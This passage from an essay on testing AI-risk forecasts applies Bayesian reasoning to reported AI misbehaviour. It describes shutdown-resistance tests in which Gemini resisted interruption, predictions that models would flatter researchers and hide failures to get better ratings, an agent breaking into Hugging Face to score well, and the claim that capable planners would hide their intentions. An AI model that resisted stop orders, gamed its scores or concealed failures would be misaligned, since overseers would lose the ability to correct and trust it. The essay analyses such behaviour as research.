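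Whether this refutes the theory depends on how broadly the theory is stated. Gemini's behaviour fits a narrow version well, in which an agent told to finish a task has a reason to prevent interruptions. In a broader version, training gives models a lasting drive to keep running, which would persist even after a clear order to stop. The second result counts against the broader version, at least for this model in this test.

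An invented example using Bayes' rule shows why the wording mattered so much. Suppose a reader gives the broader version a 1% chance of being true and expects resistance 80% of the time if it is. If ambiguous instructions alone would produce resistance 60% of the time, seeing it raises the reader's estimate only to 1.3%. Clear instructions might reduce that 60% to 5%. Seeing resistance would then raise the estimate to 14%, and not seeing it would lower the estimate to 0.2%.

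A defender of the broader version could reply that today's models get most of their goals from instructions, so changing the instructions changes the goal. A better test would be to train a lasting goal into a small model and see whether it resists a clear order to stop. Developers also can't count on every user to write clear instructions, so even the narrow version describes a practical danger.

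#### Gaming the measure

Predicting that programs will cheat on their own score is now easy, since EURISKO's rule H59 did so about forty years ago. *AI 2027* predicted more specifically that a model in late 2025 would often tell researchers what they wanted to hear and, in a few rigged demonstrations, would hide evidence that it had failed, in order to get better ratings.

The AI Futures Project gave no clear verdict on those two predictions. It tried to grade another, which said that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. A possible exception was xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". But the prediction excluded behaviour that users had encouraged, and users had partly encouraged Grok's. There was no judge or rule for mixed cases, so the graders left the prediction unresolved.

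The Hugging Face break-in is better evidence that agents can take harmful actions to score well. But the test had reduced safeguards and tasks that may have been impossible, so we can't infer from it how often agents would do this in ordinary use. To estimate that, researchers would need to count cheating attempts over many runs with solvable tasks and normal safeguards, and compare the count with a forecast made beforehand.

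### When the predicted event is a catastrophe

A prediction that AI will kill everyone can't be tested the way other predictions can. If it comes true, nobody will be left to confirm it, and until then whoever made it can keep postponing the date.

The usual reply is that a theory of catastrophe should also predict earlier events. Suppose an observer gives such a theory a 10% chance of being right. The observer thinks weak agents have a 70% chance of evading clear stop commands by the end of 2028 if the theory is right, and a 20% chance if it is wrong. Seeing this behaviour should raise the observer's confidence in the theory to 28%, and not seeing it by then should lower it to 4%.

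The observer thinks there is a 25% chance of seeing the behaviour, so the average of the two possible later estimates is 25% of 28% plus 75% of 4%, or 10%. This average always equals the original estimate, so an observer can't consistently expect both outcomes to strengthen the theory. A theorist who treats misbehaviour as confirmation and good behaviour as a sign of hidden plotting has made no prediction. Cohen and colleagues' argument that capable planners would hide their intentions avoids this mistake if it is paired with a prediction about weaker agents that can't yet hide well.

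METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025) tried a related method. They gave 8 experts and 10 superforecasters several hypothetical results about AI's ability to do AI research, and asked how much progress would speed up and what would happen to society in each case. If one of those results occurs, readers can check which forecasters said it would matter and whether the effects they expected follow.

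People who make accurate intermediate predictions may not be right about the final one. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Accuracy about benchmarks therefore did little to show whose view of extinction to trust. The next group of questions, which will be answered in 2030, includes more about AI's wider effects.

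One useful intermediate question, which can already be answered with METR's tests, is when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The result won't settle whether such a model is dangerous, but theorists can say now what the model should do if their theory is right.
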